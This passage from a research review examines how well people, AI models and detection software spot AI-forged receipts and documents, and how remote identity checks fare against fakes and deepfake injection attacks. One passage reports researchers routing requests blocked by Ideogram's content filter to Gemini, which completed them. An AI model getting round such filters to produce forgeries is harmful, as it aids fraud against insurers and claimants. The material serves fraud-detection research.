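Participants' written reasons help to explain the results for receipts. People who wrongly rejected a real receipt mentioned creases that didn't join up, paper that wasn't a clean rectangle and text that was out of line. These defects are ordinary in thermal paper that has been carried in a pocket for a week. About half of the reasons given for correctly accepting a real receipt amounted to little more than that it looked real.

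The 51.3% rate may be higher than a claims office would see. The website disabled zooming and showed images at most 450 pixels high, so small print could have been hard to read. The participants wrote 98% of their reasons in Chinese, so if many receipts came from other countries, their unfamiliar layouts could have looked wrong. The category contained only 20 real images, so a few unusual ones would have a large effect on the rate.

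Detection depended more on the generator than on the category. People spotted 93.0% of the images from the weakest generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max, which is no better than guessing. All six generators date from late 2025 or early 2026, and Tan and colleagues expect newer models to change the exact figures within weeks.

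They also gave the full set of images to four general-purpose AI models, which made the opposite mistake. In 800 judgements of real images, the models never called one synthetic, but on average they missed 56% of the synthetic images and 94% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Receipts were an exception. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly judged 90.0% of receipts and lists, compared with 60.8% for people. Since it accepted every real one, it must have detected about 88% of the fakes. Three purpose-built detectors did far worse than the general models, detecting between 0% and 9.2% of the synthetic images.

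People and models tended to be wrong about different images. People were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of images, while the models were right and most people wrong on 10.4%. Both were wrong on 15.2%, so even a perfect way of combining their judgments would misjudge about one image in seven.

### Realism scores and receipts that don't add up

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, tested only receipts and found far fewer false rejections. They used OpenAI's models to write and then render 935 receipts for 159 kinds of merchant, and added 300 genuine ones from public collections. Thirty crowd workers rated how realistic each receipt looked from 1 to 5, taking a median of 14 seconds. The paper says each person rated about 100 receipts, but the number of ratings reported works out to about 46 per person.

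The workers gave the AI receipts an average score of 2.60 and the genuine ones 4.47. The researchers counted any score of 3 or below as a rejection, because they had not asked the workers whether a receipt was fake. They also reported the results for other cut-offs. Five AI models judged the same receipts and were asked directly whether each one was fake.

| Judge | AI receipts caught | Genuine receipts rejected |
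|---|---|---|
| People, rejecting scores of 1–2 | 48.5% | 6.0% |
| People, rejecting scores of 1–3 | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| People, rejecting scores of 1–4 | 93.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison favours the software because the models were told to check the sums, the tax and the merchant's address, while the people were told to judge only appearance. Zhang, Ren and colleagues argue that bad arithmetic was the main giveaway, because the image generator drew digits without calculating. Claude reported that the subtotal didn't match the items on 97.2% of the AI receipts, and Gemini on 85.9%.

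That evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody independently checked the sums. Grok 4 reported bad subtotals on 96.0% of the AI receipts, but it also called nine in ten genuine receipts fake, so its reports may be unreliable. The published error rates cover only the AI receipts, so it is unclear how often the models also reported errors in genuine totals, for example by misreading a faded digit.

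Zhang, Ren and colleagues expect the arithmetic signal to fade as generators improve. They estimated the effect by rescoring the same receipts without the detections that depended on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged receipts that were fake, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. But they didn't test any receipts made with correct sums. Ren, of Scam.ai, is the corresponding author of this study and the loan experiment, so both have the same commercial interest.

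### Why looking harder can backfire

People rejected 12.0% of genuine receipts in one experiment and 51.3% in the other. The participants, receipts and generators all differed, but I suspect much of the gap comes from the question participants were asked.

 The crowd workers were rating realism. Tan's volunteers were hunting for fakes, and knew there were some to find.

Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays* describes a study in which 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries assessed a mixture of real and AI-generated X-rays as if for a diagnosis, before learning that some were synthetic. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that 7 of the 17 noticed anything synthetic without prompting. This figure is a share of readers and doesn't measure how many synthetic images they missed. Once they knew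 that some X-rays were synthetic, the radiologists classified 75% of one set correctly and 70% of the other.

Training could make reviewers better at telling real from fake, or just more likely to call a document fake. The cut-offs in the receipt table show how the second effect would harm honest claimants. Rejecting scores of 4 and below, instead of 3 and below, raises the share of fakes caught from 77.0% to 93.1%, and the share of genuine receipts rejected from 12.0% to 30.7%. With 900 honest claims and 100 false ones, the stricter rule stops 16 more false claims and refuses 168 more honest ones.

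Lessons in spotting visual flaws seem likely to have this second effect, because genuine photographs are full of flaws. Advice to insurance staff in Claims Journal (2026) lists shadows that fall the wrong way, mismatched reflections and unreadable background text. These clues may still work against weaker generators, but fakes will have fewer of them as generators improve, while honest claimants will still photograph crumpled paper in bad light. Tan and colleagues point out that their volunteers already paid attention to odd text on receipts, so a reminder wouldn't help. They suggest teaching reviewers what ordinary damage looks like instead.

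None of these experiments tested a training course. The X-ray researchers published practice quizzes, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* from RSNA, the radiology society behind the journal, but that doesn't show that training works. Tan's volunteers were about as accurate on their last five images (64.2%) as on their first five (63.2%), although 20 images is very little practice. Reviewers' own sense of their skill isn't much of a guide either, because they don't notice the fakes that fool them. One contributor to advice from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me".

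### What comparing facts adds

A crease doesn't show whether a receipt is genuine, but an account number that changes halfway through a statement needs an explanation. A handler can ask the claimant about the change and record why the claim was stopped. This is consistent with the loan reviewers' results, since every useful concern they raised came from a comparison.

However, people were bad at comparing the two numbers, especially when they were in different files. Software can extract account numbers, names and dates from every document and list the disagreements, and the handler would then decide which ones matter. Many of the disagreements won't matter. Ren and colleagues note that honest applicants can have several accounts, change address, or hold documents that mask numbers in different ways, but they didn't measure how often such a check would flag genuine packages.

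Agreement between documents proves less than disagreement, because a consistent set can still belong to someone else, as the transaction histories in the loan experiment did. Comparing documents with each other catches careless forgeries, but catching a careful one may still require checking with the source.

### A handler with a few minutes

More time spent looking at a picture may not help much. In Tan and colleagues' study, the fastest fifth of answers took a median of 12 seconds and were 72.0% correct, while the slowest fifth took a median of 123 seconds and were 60.6% correct. Hard images probably take longer, so this doesn't mean that handlers should rush, but it does suggest that a handler who is still undecided after a minute would do better to check a fact than to keep looking.

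A handler's doubt is useful information if the handler can record it. Volunteers who were completely certain were right 82% of the time, compared with about 30% for those whose confidence was one step above guessing. Of the 146 "Unsure" answers, 94 were about real images. An office that refused claims whenever a handler was unsure would therefore refuse mostly honest people, even with half the images fake. The share of fakes is presumably lower in most claims systems.

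A reviewer can quickly compare a single receipt with the claim form and the terms of the scheme, checking whether the items add up to the total, whether the purchase date falls in the period covered, and whether the shop sold the product. A contributor to the ICAEW advice stresses that this reasoning only works if reviewers have time to stand back and think. Claims Journal also recommends phoning the vendor, which makes sense for a $4,000 repair estimate but would cost much of a $30 payment. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note to insurers, suggests asking for several photographs with an object for scale, or a live video in which the adjuster directs the camera. It also warns against overcorrecting and so delaying or wrongly denying genuine claims.

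Nobody normally tells a handler that the next file is forged, so the loan reviewers are probably a better guide than Tan's volunteers. If handlers stopped only 10.6% of forged documents, 89% would pass, far above the 7% break-even rate in the $30 example. After a warning about a wave of fake receipts, handlers' situation would be more like the volunteers'. At the volunteers' error rates, handlers checking 900 genuine and 100 forged receipts would wrongly refuse about 460 genuine ones and catch 71 forgeries.

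## Experiments on software that forges and detects documents

A claims office that can't rely on its staff to spot forgeries may turn to detection software. Researchers have tested several of these programs, mostly on forgeries that other software made for the tests.

### How reliably software edits a document

AI agents, models that carry out a task by running programs, can edit the text inside a PDF instead of drawing a new picture of the page, as they did for the loan experiment. *Agents That Edit Documents*, a September 2026 paper, compared agents with a non-agentic control. Ren and colleagues, who all worked on that paper, cite it as having established that agents can make requested edits to real financial PDFs. Their loan experiment gives some idea of how often the edits work, since 134 of 141 possible forgeries (95%) passed the team's checks on individual files.

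Passing those checks didn't show that a forgery was good, since about three-quarters of the files that reviewers examined still had mismatched numbers, and some payslips still had the real owner's name in the PDF's bookmarks. Agents can probably do better, because the team chose not to fix the mismatches.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, used AI image editors to change one number in each of 4,061 pictures of real receipts and forms. Each edit took less than a second and cost about one cent, compared with the five cents assumed for a generated receipt in the $30 example. The one cent doesn't cover the time of the researchers, who looked at every picture themselves.

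Wu and colleagues began with seven image editors and kept two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Ideogram v2 Edit. Four of the others produced nothing usable in 320 trials. Their output typically had wrong digits, garbled text or blurring. The fifth needed too much computer memory to run at scale. Wu and colleagues blamed the design of the rejected tools, which can draw but don't process language well enough to put the right characters in the right place. The rejected tools included OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Within about two months, researchers had used its successor, GPT-Image-2, to forge more than 3,000 documents.

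The tools' refusals made little difference. Ideogram's content filter blocked about a sixth of requests, mainly because the pictures showed real business addresses or government text. The researchers sent the blocked requests to Gemini, which completed all of them.

These results apply to ordinary paperwork. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* found that public image models copy the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features, which shop receipts mostly lack.

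### What detection software examines

Some detectors look for traces in the image itself. A camera leaves faint noise across a photograph, and JPEG compression leaves a grid of small blocks. A patch pasted in from elsewhere disturbs both, and image generators leave statistical patterns. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues report in *TGIF2* that software for locating edits works when someone pastes a generated patch into an otherwise untouched photograph, but struggles when the generator redraws the entire picture. Software for recognising synthetic images can detect the redrawn picture, but it can't show which part of the content changed.

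Ordinary handling destroys much of this evidence. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many detectors fell to nearly 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, after JPEG compression at quality 95, which is too light for most people to notice. A screenshot replaces the original pixels with whatever the screen displayed. When someone prints a page and photographs the print, the camera adds the same noise to the altered and unaltered parts.

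Photographing a screen leaves traces such as interference stripes and glare, and some software checks for them. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) is a test set for that software, with 497 ordinary photographs of receipts and 804 of receipts displayed on a screen. In a settlement, a photograph of a screen would be a weak fraud indicator, because many honest people have only an emailed receipt and may well photograph their laptop.

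Other detectors examine the file rather than the image. A PDF can record which program made it, when, with which fonts, and whether someone saved changes later. Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026), in *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection*, combine eight checks into one risk score, including checks on metadata, fonts, internal structure and anything laid over the original page. But honest issuers also build files in odd ways, so *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) compares each file with how its supposed issuer normally builds them. One of its two invented issuers adds a digital signature after creating each document, so all its genuine files show a later change, and a general rule against such changes would reject them all.

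This evidence disappears if the claimant prints, photographs or screenshots the document, because the copy is a new file with its own history. Compressing a PDF can also rewrite much of its structure. File checks are therefore most useful where a scheme can insist on the original download, but that requirement would shut out people who get their statements on paper.

Copying interferes least with checks on a document's contents. A check can still catch items that don't add up to the total in a photograph of a printout, provided that compression hasn't blurred the digits. Writing a separate rule for every type of document takes work, and *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can write the rules as computer code. Some rules would be simple, such as a limit on dates. A sensible limit would catch one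 edit in Wu and colleagues' collection, which changed "2019/2020" on a form to "2319/2920".

The last approach relies on provenance marks, which record where a file came from. One kind is signed metadata that follows the C2PA standard. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* reports that OpenAI attached this metadata to every image from its GPT-4o model, but that people need a special tool to see it and may be able to remove it. Screenshots and printouts don't carry the metadata, because it is part of the file and not of the picture. Another kind is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels. It may survive a screenshot or mild compression, but printing and rephotographing tend to distort it, and only someone with the right detector can read it.

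A missing AI mark doesn't prove that a document is genuine, because plenty of software adds none and copying may have removed it. Finding a mark doesn't prove fraud either, because someone might have used an AI tool to sharpen a blurry photograph of a genuine receipt. A digital signature from the issuer is better evidence. A valid signature on a bank statement shows that nobody has altered the file since the bank signed it. But few shops sign their receipts, and a photograph of a signed statement doesn't carry the signature.

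### Detectors on unfamiliar forgeries

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with a score called AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Wu and colleagues tested three detectors on 812 pictures they had edited and 812 untouched ones. TruFor looks for edits in any kind of photograph, and DocTamper was trained on documents with conventional edits. The third was GPT-4o, a general AI model, which they asked whether any number had been altered. It scored 0.509. The earlier scores for TruFor and DocTamper come from their makers' own tests.

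| What the detector had to rank | TruFor | DocTamper |
|---|---|---|
| Its makers' own test material | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Receipts and forms edited with Gemini or Ideogram | 0.751 | 0.563 |
| Receipts and forms edited with GPT-Image-2 | 0.599 | 0.585 |

TruFor's score also varied with the editing tool, from 0.778 for Gemini to 0.521 for Ideogram, although the Ideogram score is based on only 85 pictures.

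The table doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the kind of image also changes between the first row and the second. TruFor's home test used ordinary photographs, so some of its fall comes from the switch to documents, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. DocTamper does badly on unfamiliar documents even when no AI is involved. In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran it on receipts that people had altered with GIMP and Paint. Its F1 score, which here counts altered pixels instead of whole receipts, fell to 0.002, from 0.914 on its own test set. A detector can therefore fail in a claims office simply because the office handles a different kind of paperwork.

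The edits weren't typical of claims fraud either. About a third of them changed a shop's telephone number or a number in its address, which would seldom increase a payout. Where an edit changed a total, the editor didn't adjust the items to match, so checking the sums might have caught some forgeries that GPT-4o missed.

The bottom row of the table comes from *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), which Wu, Zhou and Ren also worked on. The team used GPT-Image-2 to change totals, dates and transaction numbers on receipts and business forms, then tested whether the same model could detect the fakes. It classified them as genuine nearly 85% of the time and did worse with more detailed instructions, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. People scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

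There's no strong reason to expect a model to recognise images it generated. It has no memory of making them, and it will probably find its own receipts plausible because it drew them to look that way. The 85% could also reflect a general tendency not to call anything fake, as with the models in Tan and colleagues' study that never called a real photograph synthetic. Either way, asking a chatbot whether a receipt is real is a poor check when used alone.

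Fu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They had the same AI models redraw 545 camera photographs of documents, such as books, receipts and tickets, and 545 of other scenes. They then tested how well six detectors could separate the redrawn pictures from the originals. The average AUC was 0.77 for ordinary scenes and 0.70 for documents, and every detector scored lower on documents. Since the generators and settings were identical, the gap must come from the documents themselves.

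Part of the explanation seems to be that the traces of AI generation are strongest around printed characters, but detectors commonly examine only a crop from the middle of the picture, which may contain little text. Training on crops with dense text improved accuracy by 8.9 points over the best existing method. On the full collection, AIGDoc, which has 27,000 AI-generated documents from 13 generation methods, training on documents also narrowed the gap only partly.

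In the same experiment, detection depended heavily on the generator. DDA, the strongest of the six detectors, caught 95% of the documents redrawn with a component of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that often appears in detectors' training data. It caught only 58% of those that a newer model, FLUX.1-dev, had almost completely redrawn, and 23% of those that FLUX had changed lightly. A light redraw of a genuine receipt may be harmless. None of the pictures contained a false fact, so the experiment measures how well software detects AI processing, not how well it detects false information.

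Ren is the corresponding author of both *AIForge-Doc* and *DocForge-Bench*, and Scam.ai would benefit if buyers concluded that free detectors don't work. None of these papers tested Scam.ai's product, so they don't support buying it. Fu and colleagues, who work at a university in Nanjing and at the Chinese technology company Baidu, also found that detectors perform poorly on documents, which makes the general result easier to believe.

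### Ranking well and deciding badly

A detector can be good at ranking pixels by how suspicious they are and still be useless for deciding which ones to flag. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 detectors, as released by their makers, on eight sets of altered documents that all predate generative editing. These detectors give every pixel a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and normally flag any pixel above 0.5.

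Suppose a picture of a receipt has a million pixels and the forger altered 10,000 of them. The detector flags 200,000 pixels, including 6,000 of the altered ones. It ranked the pixels fairly well, flagging 60% of the altered ones and only 20% of the rest. But 97% of the pixels it flagged are untouched, and its F1 score is 0.06. TruFor behaved similarly, flagging roughly 15–25% of the pixels in documents where the typical forgery covered less than 1%.

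FFDN, a detector of forged documents, had a pixel AUC of 0.904 but an F1 of 0.043 on one set of altered receipts. On six of the eight sets, no detector reached an F1 of 0.3, the study's modest standard for reliability.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main fault is the detection threshold. On one dataset, tuning the threshold on ten sample documents raised the F1 score of a detector called PSCC-Net from 0.104 to 0.255, and using 200 samples raised it to 0.319. According to the abstract, ten samples close 39–55% of the gap to the best possible thresholds, but the 55% figure came from 200 samples.

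Their diagnosis is too simple, though. The thresholds that helped were between 0.02 and 0.15, which means those detectors had been flagging too few pixels, whereas TruFor flagged too many. An office that buys a detector can't assume it knows whether the default threshold is too high or too low. Tuning the threshold also helps only so much. Calculating back from the published figures gives FFDN an F1 score of only about 0.16 on the receipts, even with the ideal threshold for each picture. Two of the eight combinations the researchers tried got worse after tuning.

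To tune a detection threshold, offices need documents they know are forged, but they refuse most suspicious claims without establishing whether they were fraudulent. New generators could also make the threshold obsolete without anyone noticing.

*DocForge-Bench* can't show how many honest claimants a detector would turn away, because its scores leave out unaltered documents. A claims office has to accept or refuse whole documents, so the more useful figure is the share of forgeries caught at a tolerable rate of false rejections. Fu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to pass 95% of genuine pictures. At that threshold, DDA caught 59% of the AI versions, although it had a respectable AUC of 0.87 on documents. If 900 claimants sent genuine documents and 100 sent generated ones, it would reject 45 of the honest claimants and accept 41 fakes.

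In *SYNCRED-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to entirely invented documents. They used GPT Image 2 to make 600 fake notices, certificates, receipts, screenshots and similar items, and collected 450 real ones. The table shows the share of fakes each system caught at its normal setting, the share of real images it wrongly called fake, and the share of fakes it could catch if it wrongly called no more than 5% of real images fake.

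| System | Fakes caught | Real images called fake | Fakes caught with at most 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| AI or Not (commercial detector) | 53.7% | 6.7% | 50.4% |
| GLM-5V Turbo | 59.7% | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

GLM-5V Turbo did not outperform the detector AI or Not once false alarms were counted, although it appeared to catch more fakes. Changing its threshold would not fix this, because the model was about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. With false alarms limited to 5%, 15 general AI models caught an average of 10.5% of fakes, and three free detectors averaged under 5%.

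The best systems also differed on images made to look like photographs of a screen. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 39% of these, compared with 82% of clean digital images. Hive caught 95% of them and 77% of the clean images. GPT Image 2 had drawn the glare and stripes, so photographs of a real screen could affect both systems differently.

Hive's result is probably the most encouraging for a claims office. On the mix of 900 genuine and 100 generated documents, Hive would reject about eight honest people and stop 75 fakes. But if it were the only check, enough fakes would get through at $2.10 per attempt to keep fraud profitable for any payout above about $8.50. Every fake in that test came from one generator, and fakes from the next one could pass more often.

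## Trials of remote identity checks

Neither people nor software can reliably spot a good fake receipt, so a claims system may do better by checking the claimant's identity. Remote identity proofing does this over the internet, usually through a phone camera, but it can't establish that the claimant bought the product.

### The steps of a remote check

US federal agencies follow the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidelines don't bind settlement administrators, but they are the clearest public description of how remote identity checks work.

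1. *Collect details.* The applicant gives a name, birth date, address and a government number, such as a Social Security number, and photographs one or two identity documents.
2. *Match them to records.* The service compares the details with an "authoritative" source, meaning the body that issued them, or a "credible" one, such as a regulated company that compiles data from many places. It also checks death records.
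3. *Validate the document.* Software or a trained person looks for signs of forgery and checks that the printed text agrees with any barcode.
4. *Compare a live face with it.* Software matches a selfie to the photograph on the document. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.
5. *Bind the result to an account.* The service opens an account, attaches a way to log in, and sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that the victim of a theft can object.

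NIST defines three levels of identity assurance. The lowest requires one document and makes the face comparison optional. The middle level lets an applicant skip the automated face match, for example by returning a code mailed to a validated home address. The highest requires the applicant to appear in person before a trained agent. At every level, knowing a Social Security number is not proof of identity, and services may not verify people by asking about their personal history.

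Stolen and synthetic identities run into trouble at different steps.

| Step | Stolen identity | Synthetic identity |
|---|---|---|
| Collect details | Passes, because the details are real | Passes, because nothing has tested them yet |
| Match to the issuer's records | Passes, unless the victim has died | Fails if the name, birth date and number don't belong together |
| Match to a credit file | Usually passes | Fails when new, may pass once the invented person has a file |
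| Validate the document | Passes with the victim's real card, but a forgery may fail | Needs a forgery that the software accepts |
| Compare the face | Fails unless the thief alters the photograph or imitates the victim's face | Passes if the card carries the fraudster's own photograph |
| Send a code or notice | The victim may receive it and complain | No victim exists to complain |

The face comparison therefore works well against someone using another person's genuine card, but it gives almost no protection against a synthetic identity, because the photo on the forged card can be the forger's own. Most of the protection in that case has to come from the document check and the records.

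### How an invented person gets a record

A new synthetic identity has no credit file. When a lender asks a credit bureau about an unknown applicant, the bureau may open a file, even if the lender then refuses the loan. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a credit card opened under a fake name to create a file. Months or years of small debts and repayments make the file look like an ordinary person's. The fraudster has to wait and repay some debts, and generative AI doesn't speed up either step.

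Children's Social Security numbers are useful for inventing adult identities because children seldom apply for credit, so nothing in the credit bureau's files conflicts with the invented adult. Until 2011, the digits indicated roughly where and when the government had issued a number, but the Social Security Administration now assigns numbers at random.

A check against the agency's own records is much harder to get past. With the customer's consent, the agency will tell a lender whether a name, birth date and number match its files. The check fails if nobody holds the number, or if the number belongs to a child with another name and birth date. A thief who has all three details of a real person will still pass, and some honest people will fail, such as a woman who changed her name when she married and never told the agency.

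NIST's standard accepts either an authoritative or a credible source for the applicant's details, and a credit bureau could qualify as credible. The choice of source matters because a patient fraudster may pass a check against a credit bureau's records but fail one with the Social Security Administration.

Estimates of the losses from synthetic identities still need to be verified. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* repeats a figure of more than $35 billion a year worldwide, and cites a survey by Forrester and Experian in which 69% of organisations thought their identity checks inadequate against AI-made documents. Experian sells identity checks, and the survey measures organisations' concern rather than their losses. The global total depends on how lenders classify their losses, because an unpaid loan to an invented person looks much like one to a real person who has stopped responding.

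### The new rules on deepfakes

In a presentation attack, a forger holds a fake card or a mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, the forger bypasses the camera and feeds forged pictures or video into the system. The 2025 revision of the NIST standard added a section on injected and forged media that covers both automated checks and live video calls.

Services must now look for signs that the video didn't come from a real camera, and check everything an applicant submits for traces of manipulation. They must test these checks on fakes and genuine material, and tell client organisations on request what share of fakes the checks missed. On live calls, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move or to pass an object in front of their face. NIST warns that matching a face doesn't stop these attacks, and that liveness checks make them harder but don't cover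 every case.

However, the new section sets no pass mark for detecting injected video. A service has to know its miss rate but needn't keep it below any limit. The standard does set limits for other checks. A document check may accept at most 10% of fakes and reject at most 10% of genuine documents, a face match may accept at most one impostor in 10,000, and a liveness check must accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks. European rules for identity proofing go further and require independent tests of how well a system detects injected biometrics, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026).

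### Trials of document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests at a facility in Maryland and publishes results without company names. In the earlier round, 12 systems examined 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes on several phone models, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS didn't release the detailed results. It recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, the source of NIST's limit.

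The 2025 round tested seven systems on cards from Maryland and California, with fakes supplied through a federal investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one system met the DHS thresholds for both fakes accepted and genuine cards rejected. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. The worst rejected over 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine card.

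Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports that the company's system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine cards, which fits the description of the best system. Vendors choose whether to reveal which system was theirs, so most named results come from those that did well.

A stricter check isn't always better for a small payment. Suppose 900 people send genuine cards and 100 send fakes, each for $30. At Microblink's error rates, the administrator would pay one fake and refuse about 28 honest people. With the system that accepted 13.8% of fakes, it would pay 14 fakes and refuse five honest people. The money wrongly paid or wrongly refused would total about $880 with the strict system and $580 with the lenient one. The strict system would have the lower total once there were more than about 180 fakes.

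A pass rate of 13.8% is above the 7% break-even rate in the earlier $30 example, and 0.88% is far below it. But that example didn't include the cost of a fake identity card. The underground seller OnlyFake charged about $15 for a fake passport or licence, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*. Adding $15 to the $2.10 cost of a claim raises the break-even rate to 57%. If the same card is used for 20 claims, it adds 75 cents to each, and the break-even rate is 9.5%. A mediocre document check could protect a single small settlement quite well but fail to protect 20 if the fraudster can reuse the card.

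The DHS results don't show how many of the fake cards, if any, came from generative AI. The survey ran its own test of publicly available detection models on generated cards unlike those they were trained on. Even the strongest missed over 25% at settings that favoured security. Image models also tend to garble text in non-Latin scripts when they edit a card.

That result seems to conflict with the finding in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that image models don't reproduce a card's forensic features. But that finding came from one researcher's close inspection, with no pass rates. An expert can look for the textures that engraving, layered plastic and special inks give a real card. A claims system normally receives a compressed phone picture that has lost much of that texture, so a forged card can fail an expert's inspection and still pass a remote check.

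### Trials of face matching and liveness

Matching a selfie to a card is the step that works best. In the 2025 round, 16 systems compared the faces of 1,632 volunteers with their documents on three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the thresholds, but three of the 16 failed to recognise genuine users more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that impostors demographically similar to the victim fooled the median system 11 times as often as impostors in general. A thief with a long list of stolen identities could choose similar-looking victims, but for a system at NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, that would raise the odds of a false match only to about one in 900.

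Liveness checks are less dependable. Passive ones analyse a picture, and active ones ask the user to do something, such as turn their head. In the earlier round, 660 people used six active and 15 passive systems, and testers staged more than 1,200 attacks. Two systems of each type stopped every attack, while one system missed 88% of those that used a screen or a printout. The median active system rejected 15% of genuine users, and the median passive system rejected none. Active systems made errors with 20% of people aged 46 and over, against 9% of younger adults, Biometric Update reports.

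In the 2025 round, passive systems again did better at accepting genuine users than at detecting attacks. Eight of the 12 met the threshold for genuine users, but only one met the threshold for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, made by Paravision, took 2.3 seconds, while an active system from Idemia took 23 seconds.

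All these attacks were presentation attacks, so the DHS figures are of little use for judging injected deepfakes. The best evidence on those is a small trial at a Czech university, reported in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). Six volunteers each completed six ordinary sessions and 12 in which freely available software replaced their face with someone else's in real time. The system asked for a random series of gestures and analysed the video. It missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions.

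| System | Attacks tested | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | Presentation | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia, active | Presentation | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed, active | Presentation | 0% | about 6% |
| Czech trial, random gestures | Injected face swaps | 2.8% | 11.1% |

Movement helped expose the swaps. The detector separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 when people sat still and 0.988 when they made the gestures. But against one of the two tools, it did worse when people covered part of the face, a gesture similar to one NIST suggests for video calls, than when they sat still (0.840 compared with 0.910). The detector was software, so a person watching the call might notice different things. Firc and colleagues conclude that services should keep retesting their gestures as the tools change.

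Face swaps also made people slower to complete gestures. The median time was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 or 4.0 in attacks, depending on the tool. Slowness is a weak sign of fraud, because an honest person with an old phone or stiff joints may be just as slow. The trial excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. Some could have been failed attacks and others honest people who gave up, so neither error rate is reliable. The trial also had only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group, so the rates for the wider public could be quite different.

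### Honest people who fail

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often commercial passive liveness systems reject genuine users when no staff are there to make sure they are well lit and facing the camera. The researchers photographed 634 paid volunteers on three phones and ran the pictures through nine systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine kept false rejections below 3% on every phone. Four did so when volunteers took the selfies by themselves with an app, and only one did in dim light. One system that had rejected nobody in office light rejected 66% of genuine iPhone pictures in dim light.

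The dim setting was between 0 and 20 lux, so it represents a bad case rather than a normal living room. The app also cropped faces differently and the lighting was warmer, so volunteers' mistakes don't account for the whole difference.

The most realistic numbers come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other US agencies. *A large-scale study of performance and equity* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,991 people who used their own phones, wherever they were, to photograph their identity cards and faces for five commercial products in random order. Any rejection counted as an error, whether the document, the face match or the liveness check caused it.

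| Product (code name) | Genuine users rejected | Groups outside the error bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Even the best product rejected one honest person in ten, which is about what NIST's limits would allow. If a document check rejects 10% of genuine cards and a face match rejects 1% of the remaining people, the two checks together reject 10.9% of honest people, not counting any errors in the liveness check.

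"None" in the last column doesn't rule out smaller gaps, because the study had too few people in some groups to detect them. For Marmot, a group's rejection rate could be anywhere from 6% to 15% and still count as equitable. NIST's rule for face matching is stricter and lets no group do more than 25% worse than everyone else, which would be a ceiling of about 13% on Marmot's overall rate. Three more products came close to the upper bound for people with the darkest skin. Before this study, GSA had found "disproportionately high" rejection of African Americans by widely used face-matching systems, according to FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates*.

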